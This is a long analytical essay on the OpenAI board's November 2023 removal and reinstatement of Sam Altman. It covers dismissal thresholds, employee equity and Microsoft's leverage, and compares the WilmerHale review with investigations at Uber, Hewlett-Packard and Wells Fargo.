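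How sure directors should be also depends on which mistake would be worse. If wrongly dismissing a good chief executive would do as much harm as wrongly keeping a bad one, they should dismiss him once they think the charge is more than 50 percent likely to be true. That threshold falls to 25 percent if wrongly keeping him would be three times as harmful as wrongly dismissing him, and rises to 75 percent if the reverse is true. A director who is 56 percent sure, the most that ten items from one source could justify in the example, would meet the first two thresholds but not the third. At 95 percent, she would meet all three. The two extra interviews therefore matter most to a director who believes a mistaken dismissal could wreck the company.

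The directors made things harder for themselves by giving a reason for removing Altman. They could have said only that they wanted a different leader, which would have needed no proof. Instead, they said he had not been "consistently candid", which was a factual claim, and people who had not seen the evidence asked for it. The law did not require the directors to convince Murati, but they had chosen her to run the company.

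### How often boards force out chief executives

Boards rarely dismiss chief executives, even where the law makes it easy. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor noted that large American companies dismissed only about 2 percent of theirs a year. He modeled how directors gradually learn from profits how able a chief executive is. To explain so low a rate, the average board in his model had to act as if a dismissal would cost at least $200 million. He concluded that most of this reflected the entrenchment of chief executives and not a real cost to shareholders, and estimated that shareholder value would be about 3 percent higher without that entrenchment.

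Many other departures are in effect dismissals. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen ignored companies' stated reasons for CEO departures and looked at how departures varied with company performance. They estimated that 38 to 55 percent of all departures would not have happened if the company had performed well.

These studies are mostly about performance, and OpenAI was doing very well in November 2023, so figures on misconduct are more relevant. Strategy&, a consulting business owned by PwC, tracks the world's 2,500 largest listed companies. In 2018, 17.5 percent of them changed their chief executive, and about a fifth of those changes (3.5 percent of the companies) were forced. Ethical lapses caused 39 percent of the forced departures, overtaking poor financial results for the first time, though this category includes scandals caused by other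 employees.

*We Studied 38 Incidents of CEO Bad Behavior and Measured Their Consequences* (2016), by David Larcker and Brian Tayan of Stanford University, examined cases from 2000 to 2015 in which a chief executive's bad behaviour became public but was not clearly illegal. About a third involved lying to the board or shareholders about a personal matter, such as by claiming a false qualification or hiding a criminal record. The chief executive eventually lost the job in 58 percent of the incidents. The share was higher in a study of cases where a regulator had established wrongdoing. For *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had identified as responsible for misstating companies' accounts, and 93 percent had lost their jobs by the time the enforcement action ended.

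The two samples differ in many ways, but the gap between 58 and 93 percent is consistent with boards wanting somebody else to establish the facts first. OpenAI's directors had no regulator's finding and no public scandal. Both studies include only misconduct that came to light, so they don't show how often directors privately conclude that a chief executive is dishonest and keep him anyway.

### Choosing a response

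Directors who doubt their chief executive have several options short of dismissal. These differ mainly in how much the board needs to know before acting and how much warning they give the chief executive.

**New reporting rules** need the least proof, because they make sense whether the chief executive has been lying or merely careless. The board could have required the DSB to send its decisions straight to the directors, and any claim about legal advice to come from the lawyer who gave it. Those rules would probably have settled the GPT-4 Turbo dispute in an afternoon. But the people sending the reports would still work for the chief executive. By Toner's account, OpenAI's directors had been trying something similar and had not found it enough.

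**A warning with conditions** goes further. The board describes specific episodes in writing, hears his answer, and says what must change and by when. This is the fairest option because he learns what the charges are. It can also make the next decision easier. If he agrees to tell the board about every planned release and then fails to, the directors no longer have to argue about whether there is a pattern. But they must be able to detect a breach, and a warning gives him months to find allies, which was a serious drawback for a board whose majority depended on every one of four votes.

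**Leave during an inquiry** most directly addresses the fear that Altman would block an investigation. The board would suspend his authority for a fixed period, appoint someone to run the company and have outside lawyers interview the staff. Employees could speak while he had no power over their jobs, and the directors wouldn't have to claim they had proved anything. The four directors had the votes to do this, but they would also have had to remove him from the board, or at least keep him out of its discussions of the inquiry.

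This option looks like the best fit for the evidence the directors are known to have had. It would have let them talk openly to Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon. It might still have failed, because suspending the industry's most famous chief executive would have been public, and employees and investors who feared for the company could have reacted much as they did to the dismissal. But asking people to wait six weeks for a report is easier than asking them to accept a decision the board will not explain.

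**A negotiated exit** avoids a public fight. The board and the chief executive agree on a date, a successor and a statement. The findings of Jenter and Lewellen suggest that many apparently voluntary departures happen under pressure. Because the chief executive has to consent, he gets notice and bargaining power. Quiet exits also leave later boards unsure why he left. Toner has said that Altman's firing from Y Combinator was "hushed up at the time", though Graham denies that it happened. If Y Combinator had left a clear account of his departure, Sutskever would not have had to rely on a third-hand story.

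**Dismissal** ends the chief executive's authority at once. It suits a board that has already tested the allegations, has a successor who believes in the decision, and can explain the decision to the remaining staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had partly tested the allegations. They turned to Murati as the successor, but she wanted Altman to keep his job.

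## Carrying out a removal, and why OpenAI's was reversed in five days

On Thursday 16 November 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The bylaws required little more than those four signatures. To keep Altman out, the directors also needed the cooperation of executives, staff, investors and Microsoft, but they had approached almost none of them.

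### From Thursday's signatures to Tuesday's settlement

The directors told Murati on Thursday evening, which left her less than a day to prepare. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. In an email that GeekWire quotes from court documents, Scott wrote that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". The board told Altman at noon, California time, on a video call, and published its "consistently candid" statement almost immediately. At a staff meeting two hours later, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. By that night Brockman and a handful of researchers had resigned, including Pachocki, whom Sutskever's memo had presented as someone Altman misled.

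By Saturday the directors were already discussing Altman's return. Press reports said they agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, then let the deadline pass. In a meeting, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. She had a legal point, since a charity's directors have a duty to its purpose rather than its survival, but this was hard for employees to hear.

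Altman spent the weekend planning his return with Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, and others. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft's lawyers spent Saturday setting up a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and his colleagues, and had the papers ready to file on Monday morning.

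On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, Kwon and Lightcap pressed for a new board, and Murati used her position as interim chief executive to rehire Altman. The directors were looking for someone to replace her. Nat Friedman, former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned down the job before Shear accepted.

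Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Murati wrote "Sam this is very bad". The surrounding messages show she meant that the directors were standing by their decision and wanted another chief executive in place that night. She described Shear as "rando twitch guy" and hoped that Nadella could "help undo this". Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

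On Monday, employees threatened in a letter to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. Press counts vary slightly, but the usual figure is 745 signatures from 770 employees. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, leaving three directors in favour of the removal. Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", and Scott asked whether it was "for real this time".

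On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible new directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Nadella rejected one name, and Scott gave one a "Strong strong no". Altman eventually proposed Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. GeekWire reports that Smith considered Summers too risky because he was "so mercurial", but Altman wrote that he would accept Summers to save the company. OpenAI announced the agreement that night.

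Altman had also made concessions. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) reported on Wednesday 22 November that he and Brockman had not regained their board seats and that he had accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had previously suggested him as a director. She recalled that Taylor may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

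### The talks with Anthropic

During the weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger that would have put its leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call, and that a second call followed with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Anthropic's leaders expressed "excitement" but raised practical obstacles, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The talks ended very quickly.

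Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the idea but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. After the transcript became public, Toner wrote that she had not made the call happen and that she disagreed with his recollection of the others' support, Marketing AI Institute reports. Both were on the board at the time, and no published record of the calls shows whose account is correct.

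Even if Anthropic had agreed to merge, the deal would probably not have helped the directors. Employees who already suspected a coup would have learned that a competitor was taking over their company, and OpenAI's lawyers later used Toner's former link to Open Philanthropy to suggest that she favoured Anthropic. The directors seem to have had no settled plan for who would run OpenAI, since they were discussing a merger within two days of appointing Murati.

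### What an employee stood to lose

Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading an offer to buy employees' stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December. Fortune (2023) reported on the Monday after the dismissal that the buyers had not yet wired the money, and called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

The employees held rights to part of OpenAI's future profits rather than ordinary shares, as Siegler explains in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. They could not sell these rights on a stock exchange, so an organised sale was a rare chance to turn them into cash.

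The best public estimate of the total is in a text Lightcap sent to Altman and Nadella while Microsoft was preparing to hire the staff. He estimated that paying employees for their stakes would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the $4 billion difference was Sutskever's vested stake, the part he had already earned. The $25 billion averages about $32.5 million for each of the other 769 employees.

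It is unclear which price Lightcap used. Siegler notes that $29 billion was also OpenAI's whole valuation in earlier private sales, and supposes that Microsoft was treating the employees' stakes as the entire company. The table is based on the price in the Thrive offer, which Lightcap seems more likely to have used. That offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so the employees would have held about a third of the company, leaving the rest for Microsoft, the other investors and the nonprofit.

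| What happens | Average loss per employee |
|---|---|
| The sale fails, but the stakes keep their value | Nothing on paper, but $1.3 million in cash for every $1 billion the buyers would have spent |
| OpenAI's valuation falls back to $29 billion | About $21.5 million |
| OpenAI collapses and the stakes become worthless | About $32.5 million |
| Microsoft hires everyone and matches what they held | Little or nothing, if it keeps its promise |

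A cancelled sale (first row) would have been hardest on people who had planned to buy a house or pay off debts with the proceeds. The larger danger was that OpenAI's value would also fall. At a valuation of $29 billion (second row), the stakes would have lost two-thirds of their value.

These averages overstate what a typical employee held, because founders and early staff had far more than recent recruits. If a tenth of the staff held half of the $25 billion, the rest would have averaged about $18 million, or about $7 million if that tenth held four-fifths. Even $7 million is more than most people earn in a lifetime, so employees could worry about losing it without being greedy.

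Money does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever had one of the largest stakes in the company and still voted for the removal. He testified that he was not concerned that weekend about losing his stake, though his lawyer would not let him say what he had thought it was worth.

### Why 745 people could threaten to leave

An employee who resigns alone usually gives up her unvested equity, and the company hires someone else. When 97 percent of the staff threaten to leave together, the board risks having almost nobody left to run the models or train replacements. Such a threat is hard to coordinate because the first few employees to sign take a risk that the last few hundred don't.

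At OpenAI, several things lowered that risk. Employees had already publicly supported Altman by posting hearts on social media. Murati, interim chief executive until the day before, had signed first, so later signers had one of the company's most senior leaders on their side. As the list grew, a missing name became more conspicuous than a signature. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, so not signing would have felt dangerous too.

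Microsoft was also ready to employ all of the employees, and on Tuesday Scott said publicly that it would match their compensation. Stakes that employees have not yet earned normally discourage them from leaving, but Microsoft's offer largely removed that deterrent. It also let them threaten to leave without deciding whether they would.

Campbell, the former OpenAI employee who worked on preparing for AGI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about AI safety. She saw Altman's return as the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating, but she did not sign out of confidence in him.

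Two of the people who knew most about the complaints gave similar reasons. Sutskever said he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed", according to Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Murati testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field.

Three signatories are too few to show what all 745 thought, and many of the others probably did trust Altman. But by Monday they were choosing between his return and the likely break-up of the company. The letter is therefore good evidence of what they wanted that week, but only weak evidence that they thought he had been honest with the board.

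### How Microsoft had influence without a vote

Microsoft owned the computers on which OpenAI ran its models and had licences to its technology. If the staff had joined Microsoft, they could have carried on with much of the same work on the same machines. Google or Salesforce could have offered them salaries, but not OpenAI's technology or the machines it ran on. The board would have kept OpenAI's name, its charter and the right to declare that AGI had arrived, but almost none of the staff needed to build it.

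Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for each company, and had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reports. This may be why he preferred to restore the partnership. He said in his deposition that hiring everyone from OpenAI was "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than letting them join a competitor.

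*Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Microsoft's CEO denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft's offer made it safe for the employees to threaten the board themselves, so Microsoft did not need to make demands or threaten to cut off computing power.

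Soon afterwards Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Zilis, the former director, testified that this sounded like complete control and was "terrifying". Nadella told the jury he had been talking about technology and meant that Microsoft could keep building AI even if OpenAI imploded. This is plausible, but that ability was also the main reason the directors could not ignore Microsoft.

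### What the board did not explain

The directors gave the public no example of Altman's lack of candour. An internal memo to employees that weekend ruled out "malfeasance", the explanation many had assumed, but offered no other. On Sunday the board said in a second statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. This described the problem more clearly but again gave no example.

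By staying silent, the directors lost the support of the people they most needed. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them and wondered whether there had been "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen as chief executive, said he would begin an investigation into what had happened.

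Part of the difficulty was that Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and the directors could not publish her screenshots without exposing her. She did not volunteer to be identified. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her complaints had contributed to the decision. According to Toner, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, while the directors were counting on her to do that herself. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own support would decide it.

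That judgment is harsh, since Murati had less than a day's notice. She never agreed in advance to defend a dismissal she did not want, and she testified that the board's process was not one "that could be trusted". But her own texts complicate the complaint that the process was not transparent. Early on Monday she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not stay.

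The directors could have explained much of their decision without her. McCauley agreed in her deposition that six matters had contributed to it. One was that Altman had stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board. The others were his assurance that a safety panel had approved three GPT-4 features, the launch in India, ChatGPT's release, his alleged false claim that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board, and the legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo.

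Only the last of these relied on Murati's screenshots. An employee had told McCauley about India, so publishing that example might have exposed that employee. The directors knew about the other four from their own emails, meetings and conversations. Altman would have called these misunderstandings, but employees would then have had two accounts to compare.

Legal worries may also have kept the directors quiet, since a public accusation of dishonesty invites a defamation lawsuit. Toner also accused a company lawyer of trying to intimidate her, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). She said he argued that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. The argument was weaker than it sounded because their duty was to the mission, but he made it when the company really was falling apart.

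### Bad preparation, impossible odds or a bad decision

Plenty of evidence indicates that the board prepared badly. It appointed an interim chief executive who did not support the dismissal, then replaced her two days later. It gave OpenAI's largest financial backer a few minutes' warning. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". This was a serious misjudgment, because their savings depended partly on Altman's ability to raise money.

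The directors say in their defence that preparation would have revealed their plan. They had some reason to worry. Heath quotes Toner's testimony that Altman had proposed in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest that did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on. Toner thought that Altman and Brockman wanted him gone because he had become a more active director. The need for secrecy explains why the board told few people before the vote, but not why it had so little to say afterwards.

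A second explanation is that no board could have won. The employees had about $25 billion at stake, Microsoft could hire them all, and the investors wanted Altman back. No press release could have changed that. This explanation fits Monday and Tuesday well, but Friday less so. The employees' threat to leave took a weekend to organise, and Murati, who could have opposed it, helped. Microsoft's plan to hire them was expensive and awkward, and it was only Nadella's second choice. If Murati had told the staff on Friday what she had seen and promised that the share sale would go ahead if at all possible, Microsoft might have found it easier to work with her. Her account would also have carried more weight than the board's.

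Even with better preparation, the removal might have failed. Thrive's investors were free to walk away whatever she promised, and many researchers were personally loyal to Altman. Preparation would have improved the board's chances from very poor to perhaps fifty-fifty. This guess is based on how much of the pressure depended on people who were still undecided on Friday.

Altman's return is weak evidence for the third explanation, that the board was wrong about him. Hardly anyone who demanded his return had seen the evidence, and Sutskever changed sides to save the company but did not withdraw what he had written. The settlement included an investigation because the two sides had not agreed on the facts, and Altman went back to work before it began.

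The board could have been right about Altman's candour and still wrong to dismiss him. If dismissing him was likely to send nearly all of OpenAI's researchers to Microsoft, where no nonprofit would oversee them, then it put the mission at greater risk than he did. Campbell seems to have reasoned roughly this way. The directors could reply that a board that can never dismiss its chief executive isn't protecting the mission either. They could also say that nobody had shown them this danger before they voted, but it was their job to assess it.

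The most convincing account combines the first two explanations. The employees' stakes and Microsoft's computers meant that even a few mistakes by the board could undo the removal, and the secrecy it thought necessary led it to make several.

### Two removals that held

Other boards and investors have forced out powerful chief executives without having to take them back. Travis Kalanick, who co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned as its chief executive in June 2017 after months of scandal over sexual harassment and the company's culture. Uber had already hired outside lawyers to investigate, and its board had adopted their recommendations. Kalanick was on leave and a committee of executives was running the company when five investors, who together controlled about 40 percent of the votes, demanded his resignation.

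More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return, but Uber employed more than 12,000 people, not counting drivers. His departure was messy. He kept his board seat, one of the investors sued him, and the company took about ten weeks to choose a successor, Dara Khosrowshahi. But the people who would have to finance Uber wanted Kalanick gone, so he had no rich partner ready to hire the staff.

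Hewlett-Packard's case is closer to OpenAI's because the business was doing well and the board's complaint was about trust. Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive under pressure in August 2010, after outside lawyers investigated a contractor's claim of sexual harassment. The lawyers found no breach of the harassment policy, but the company said they did find inaccurate expense reports and breaches of its standards of conduct. Its general counsel said publicly that Hurd's credibility had suffered. Hurd's side denied that he had meant to hide anything. The chief financial officer, Cathie Lesjak, took over the day he resigned.

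| | Uber, 2017 | Hewlett-Packard, 2010 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inquiry beforehand** | By outside lawyers | By outside lawyers | By the directors themselves |
| **Reasons the public heard** | Published recommendations after months of scandal | Expense reports and breaches of conduct rules | Lack of candour, without examples |
| **Who took over** | A committee of executives | The chief financial officer | Murati, then Shear |
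| **Investors** | Several of the largest demanded that he go | Share price fell | Pressed for his return |
| **Employees** | Under a tenth petitioned for his return | No mass threat to leave | 97 percent threatened to leave |

Hewlett-Packard's shares fell by about 8 percent on the next trading day. Larry Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle, publicly attacked the board's decision and hired Hurd a month later. The board still stood by its decision. It had an inquiry to point to, a reason people could understand and an executive willing to take charge.

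Even with all three, OpenAI's directors would have been in a harder position than Hewlett-Packard's. Hewlett-Packard had about 300,000 employees, too many for a competitor to hire in a week. Its shareholders could sell their shares on the stock exchange whether or not Hurd stayed, while OpenAI's employees were waiting for one private sale that depended heavily on confidence in Altman.

### What the directors needed before they voted

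**The directors needed a successor who had agreed to defend the decision.** They needed to know before Thursday whether Murati thought Altman should go, and whether she would tell the staff about her own part in it. If she had refused, they could have found an outsider before removing him, or chosen a response short of dismissal. Asking her carried some risk of a leak, but she already knew about most of the complaints, and the directors had to tell her in the end.

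The directors consulted lawyers before the vote, but they also needed their own counsel during the negotiations that followed, when Kwon was pressing for a new board and a company lawyer was telling Toner that she had to resign. Counsel could have settled in advance what the directors could publish and how to answer the claim that they were legally obliged to save the company.

**A statement of reasons.** The board could have prepared a page of dated facts that exposed no employee. One entry might have read:

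> In December 2022 the chief executive told the board that a safety panel had approved three GPT-4 enhancements. We asked for the records and found that the panel had not approved all three.

The staff could have learned what "consistently candid" meant from two or three entries of this kind. The directors should also have shown Altman's answers to those entries, or explained why they had not asked him. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) quotes Nadella's complaint that "surprises are bad", and a surprise is easier to accept when it is explained.

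**Early contact with staff and partners.** Telling Microsoft days in advance might have let Altman find out, but a director could have called Nadella at noon on the day of the removal without that risk. The director could have asked him to keep OpenAI's computers running and to hold off hiring its staff for a month while outside lawyers investigated. The directors could also have met the senior researchers in small groups that afternoon, before Altman and Brockman had spoken to most of them.

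Employees at those meetings would have asked about the share sale. The board would have done better to call Thrive on Friday, ask for a short postponement and tell the staff that it wanted the sale to go ahead. Thrive did complete its offer after Altman came back. Waiting until the sale closed in early December would have removed one source of pressure, but the buyers would have paid a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion without knowing that the directors were about to dismiss the chief executive, and they might have sued.

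## Investigating afterwards and deciding what to publish

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors questioned few witnesses because they feared Altman would find out. The settlement that brought him back provided for an investigation, which no longer needed to be secret. On 8 December, a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale, a large American law firm, to conduct it. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board. It published a summary of a few hundred words but no report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

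### Who commissions a review, and what they ask

A law firm works for whoever hires it, so a board that wants an independent review keeps the chief executive's staff out of choosing the firm. The board usually appoints a special committee, a small group of directors who took no part in the events. OpenAI's committee was led by Taylor and Summers, who joined the board after it dismissed Altman and so, unlike D'Angelo, had no vote to defend.

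Taylor and Summers were less detached from the settlement. Altman had proposed both of them, and Wang reports that Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, described Microsoft's chief executive as instrumental in choosing the new board. They also owed their seats to the agreement that gave Altman his job back, and would have had to undo it if they had concluded that he should go.

Sutskever testified that he did not doubt either man's independence, which is some evidence of it, since he had written the case against Altman. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked about the integrity of the investigation itself, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge it.

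The committee also decides which questions the firm investigates. Whether Altman broke the law, whether he misled the directors and whether the new board could rely on him are separate questions, and a firm may answer one thoroughly without addressing the others. According to OpenAI, the committee asked for a review of the events concerning Altman's removal. WilmerHale also evaluated management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others it found itself.

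Critics describe a much narrower inquiry. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, summarises The New Yorker's investigation as showing that the inquiry dealt only with specific, potentially criminal conduct and that its leaders were looking for a way to acquit Altman. He calls the inquiry "mostly fake", a stronger claim than his evidence supports. Both descriptions of the scope could be partly right, since lawyers can look into many complaints and directors can then apply a narrow test to what they hear.

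OpenAI could have answered the criticism by publishing the committee's instructions or a finding on each issue that WilmerHale evaluated, but the summary contains neither. For example, it doesn't mention the "toxic culture" that McCauley described in her testimony, in which, according to Piedmont Exedra, other people at OpenAI were "copying" dishonest behaviour. A firm free to interview the whole staff could have tested that claim, which the old board could hardly have done in secret.

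### Documents and witnesses

WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, their advisers and OpenAI's executives. Sutskever has confirmed that he was interviewed.

These figures show that the review was substantial, but not how complete it was. A one-line email can count as a document, so the number of documents matters less than whose messages the lawyers searched, whether they saw texts on personal phones, and whether they had Sutskever's disappearing memos. OpenAI has not disclosed these details. It thanked "many" employees for cooperating, so some may not have cooperated.

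A private law firm cannot summon witnesses, and the people it interviews do not testify under oath. A company can order its current employees to answer questions and discipline them if they refuse, but former employees and outsiders can decline. Altman was running OpenAI throughout the review, so employees who criticised him to WilmerHale were criticising someone who would remain in charge if the committee backed him.

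Legal privilege gives witnesses some protection. Since *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), American companies have generally been able to keep confidential what employees tell company lawyers who are gathering facts for legal advice. But the privilege belongs to the company, and the lawyers normally warn each witness of this. An employee therefore could not have stopped OpenAI from disclosing her interview later.

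### What "did not mandate removal" means

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors were allowed to dismiss him but not obliged to, so each side can quote the finding. The table lists this with the other main findings.

| WilmerHale's finding | What it settles | What it leaves open |
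|---|---|---|
| The board's public statement of 17 November accurately gave its reasons | The directors did act because they thought Altman lacked candour; this was not a cover for some other motive | Whether they were right |
| There was a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the board | The relationship had failed before the dismissal | Who was responsible |
| The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners | None of these was the reason for the dismissal | Whether anything was wrong in those areas |
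| The board acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond | Altman's complaint about the process was justified | What a full inquiry would have found |
| His conduct did not mandate removal | The board could properly have kept him | Whether he misled the directors, and whether he meant to |

The finding about the board's statement (first row) helps the former directors more than people usually notice. WilmerHale concluded that they had given their real reasons, despite rumours that they had hidden a dangerous discovery or acted on a private grudge.

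WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" does not show whether he lied to the board. Neither Delaware law nor the 2016 bylaws required a board to dismiss an executive who lied to it, and in the Stanford study of chief executives' misbehaviour more than four in ten kept their jobs. A lawyer could have written those words about an honest executive whom the directors had misunderstood, or about one who had misled them several times on matters that fell short of a firing offence.

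OpenAI's silence on whether Altman was candid with the board is only weak evidence against him. If WilmerHale had concluded that he was candid, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to announce it. But OpenAI would also have been telling the public that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were wrong, and a careful lawyer might have cut the statement to avoid another fight.

The new directors later relied on the review for more than it can support. When Toner and McCauley criticised OpenAI in The Economist in May 2024, Taylor and Summers replied there that the review had not found safety concerns behind the dismissal. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objects that they were rebutting a claim the old board never made, since its stated concern was candour, not an immediate safety problem. He is right about the statement of 17 November, and Toner's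 complaint about the safety processes was also about candour.

Taylor and Summers also wrote that, in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Their experience is direct evidence about whether directors could work with him from then on. It is weaker evidence about his candour in 2022 and 2023, since an executive who has just lost his job over candour and regained it has good reason to be careful.

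### Findings that nobody wrote down

WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times. According to The New Yorker, the firm produced no written report, and many current and former employees were shocked at how little OpenAI disclosed. The committee recommended that the full board endorse Altman's return. Until that day the board had only three voting members, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so the two directors who had heard the evidence were a majority of the board they were advising.

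Three more directors joined the board with Altman in March 2024: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Others joined later. Altman told The New Yorker he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". The person is anonymous, and Altman was stating a belief, which could be mistaken without being a lie. With a written report and a list of who had read it, the board could have settled the dispute quickly.

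Memory is also a poor substitute for a written record. Summers, one of the two directors who had led the review, left the board in November 2025 after Congress released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Fortune, 2025). A new director who wants to know what WilmerHale concluded about the GPT-4 features has to ask Taylor, or ask the firm to reconstruct it from its notes. Some directors told The New Yorker that continuing doubts about the review could create "a need for another investigation".

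In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on how OpenAI's audit committee reviews potential conflicts of interest, including his, and for documents going back to 2015. OpenAI had already announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy alongside the WilmerHale summary, but didn't say what had been wrong with the old one.

### The case for saying little

OpenAI had legal reasons for caution. Musk had filed his first lawsuit against it on 29 February 2024, eight days before the announcement, and the Wall Street Journal had just reported that the federal securities regulator was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. Both Musk and the regulator could have used anything the company published about Altman's honesty. A company that publishes its lawyers' conclusions may also lose legal privilege over the interviews behind them, and people on either side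 of the dispute might have sued for defamation.

Publishing could also have exposed Murati, who was still OpenAI's chief technology officer and reported to Altman.

No law required OpenAI to take these risks. Aprill, the nonprofit scholar, says it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to disclose much (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

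These are good reasons for keeping a report confidential but much weaker reasons for not writing one. A written report from lawyers to the committee that hired them is privileged in the same way as a conversation. It can leak. A court may also order its disclosure if the company uses the review as a defence, but delivering the findings orally does not remove that risk. In *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), a dispute over backdated stock options at the chip maker Maxim, investigators delivered their findings orally to the board while the accused directors were present with their own lawyers. A Delaware judge ruled that the special committee had given up its privilege by letting them hear the findings.

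OpenAI also had options between silence and full publication. The committee could have kept a written report for current and future directors, and released a page that addressed each main allegation, such as whether Altman had told the board that a panel had approved the GPT-4 features.

### Two boards that published

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, published far more than OpenAI did. Its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission, and in September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. The independent directors hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which interviewed about 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. In April 2017 the directors released a report of about 110 pages.

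Part of the report concerns a complaint much like the one OpenAI's old board made. In May 2015, managers told a committee of directors that the bank had dismissed 230 employees over sales practices. The directors learned only from the 2016 settlement that the number was about 5,300. They concluded that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, had played down the problem to the board. They gave the dates of the meetings and disclosed that she had declined an interview on her lawyer's advice. Her lawyer publicly rejected the findings, so readers could compare a specific charge with a denial.

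The board used the findings to take back or cancel another $75 million in pay from Tolstedt and John Stumpf, the former chief executive. Publishing the report did not earn the directors much goodwill, and two weeks later the chairman, Stephen Sanger, kept his seat with only 56 percent of the vote. Anyone suing the bank could now quote its own directors, and in 2018 it paid $480 million to settle one shareholders' lawsuit. It is impossible to say how much the report added to that amount, because regulators had exposed the main facts before the directors began investigating. In August 2017, after the report came out, the bank raised its estimate of suspect accounts to about 3.5 million.

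Wells Fargo's directors had an easier choice than OpenAI's in one respect. Stumpf and Tolstedt had already left, and boards are more willing to publish criticism of people they no longer employ.

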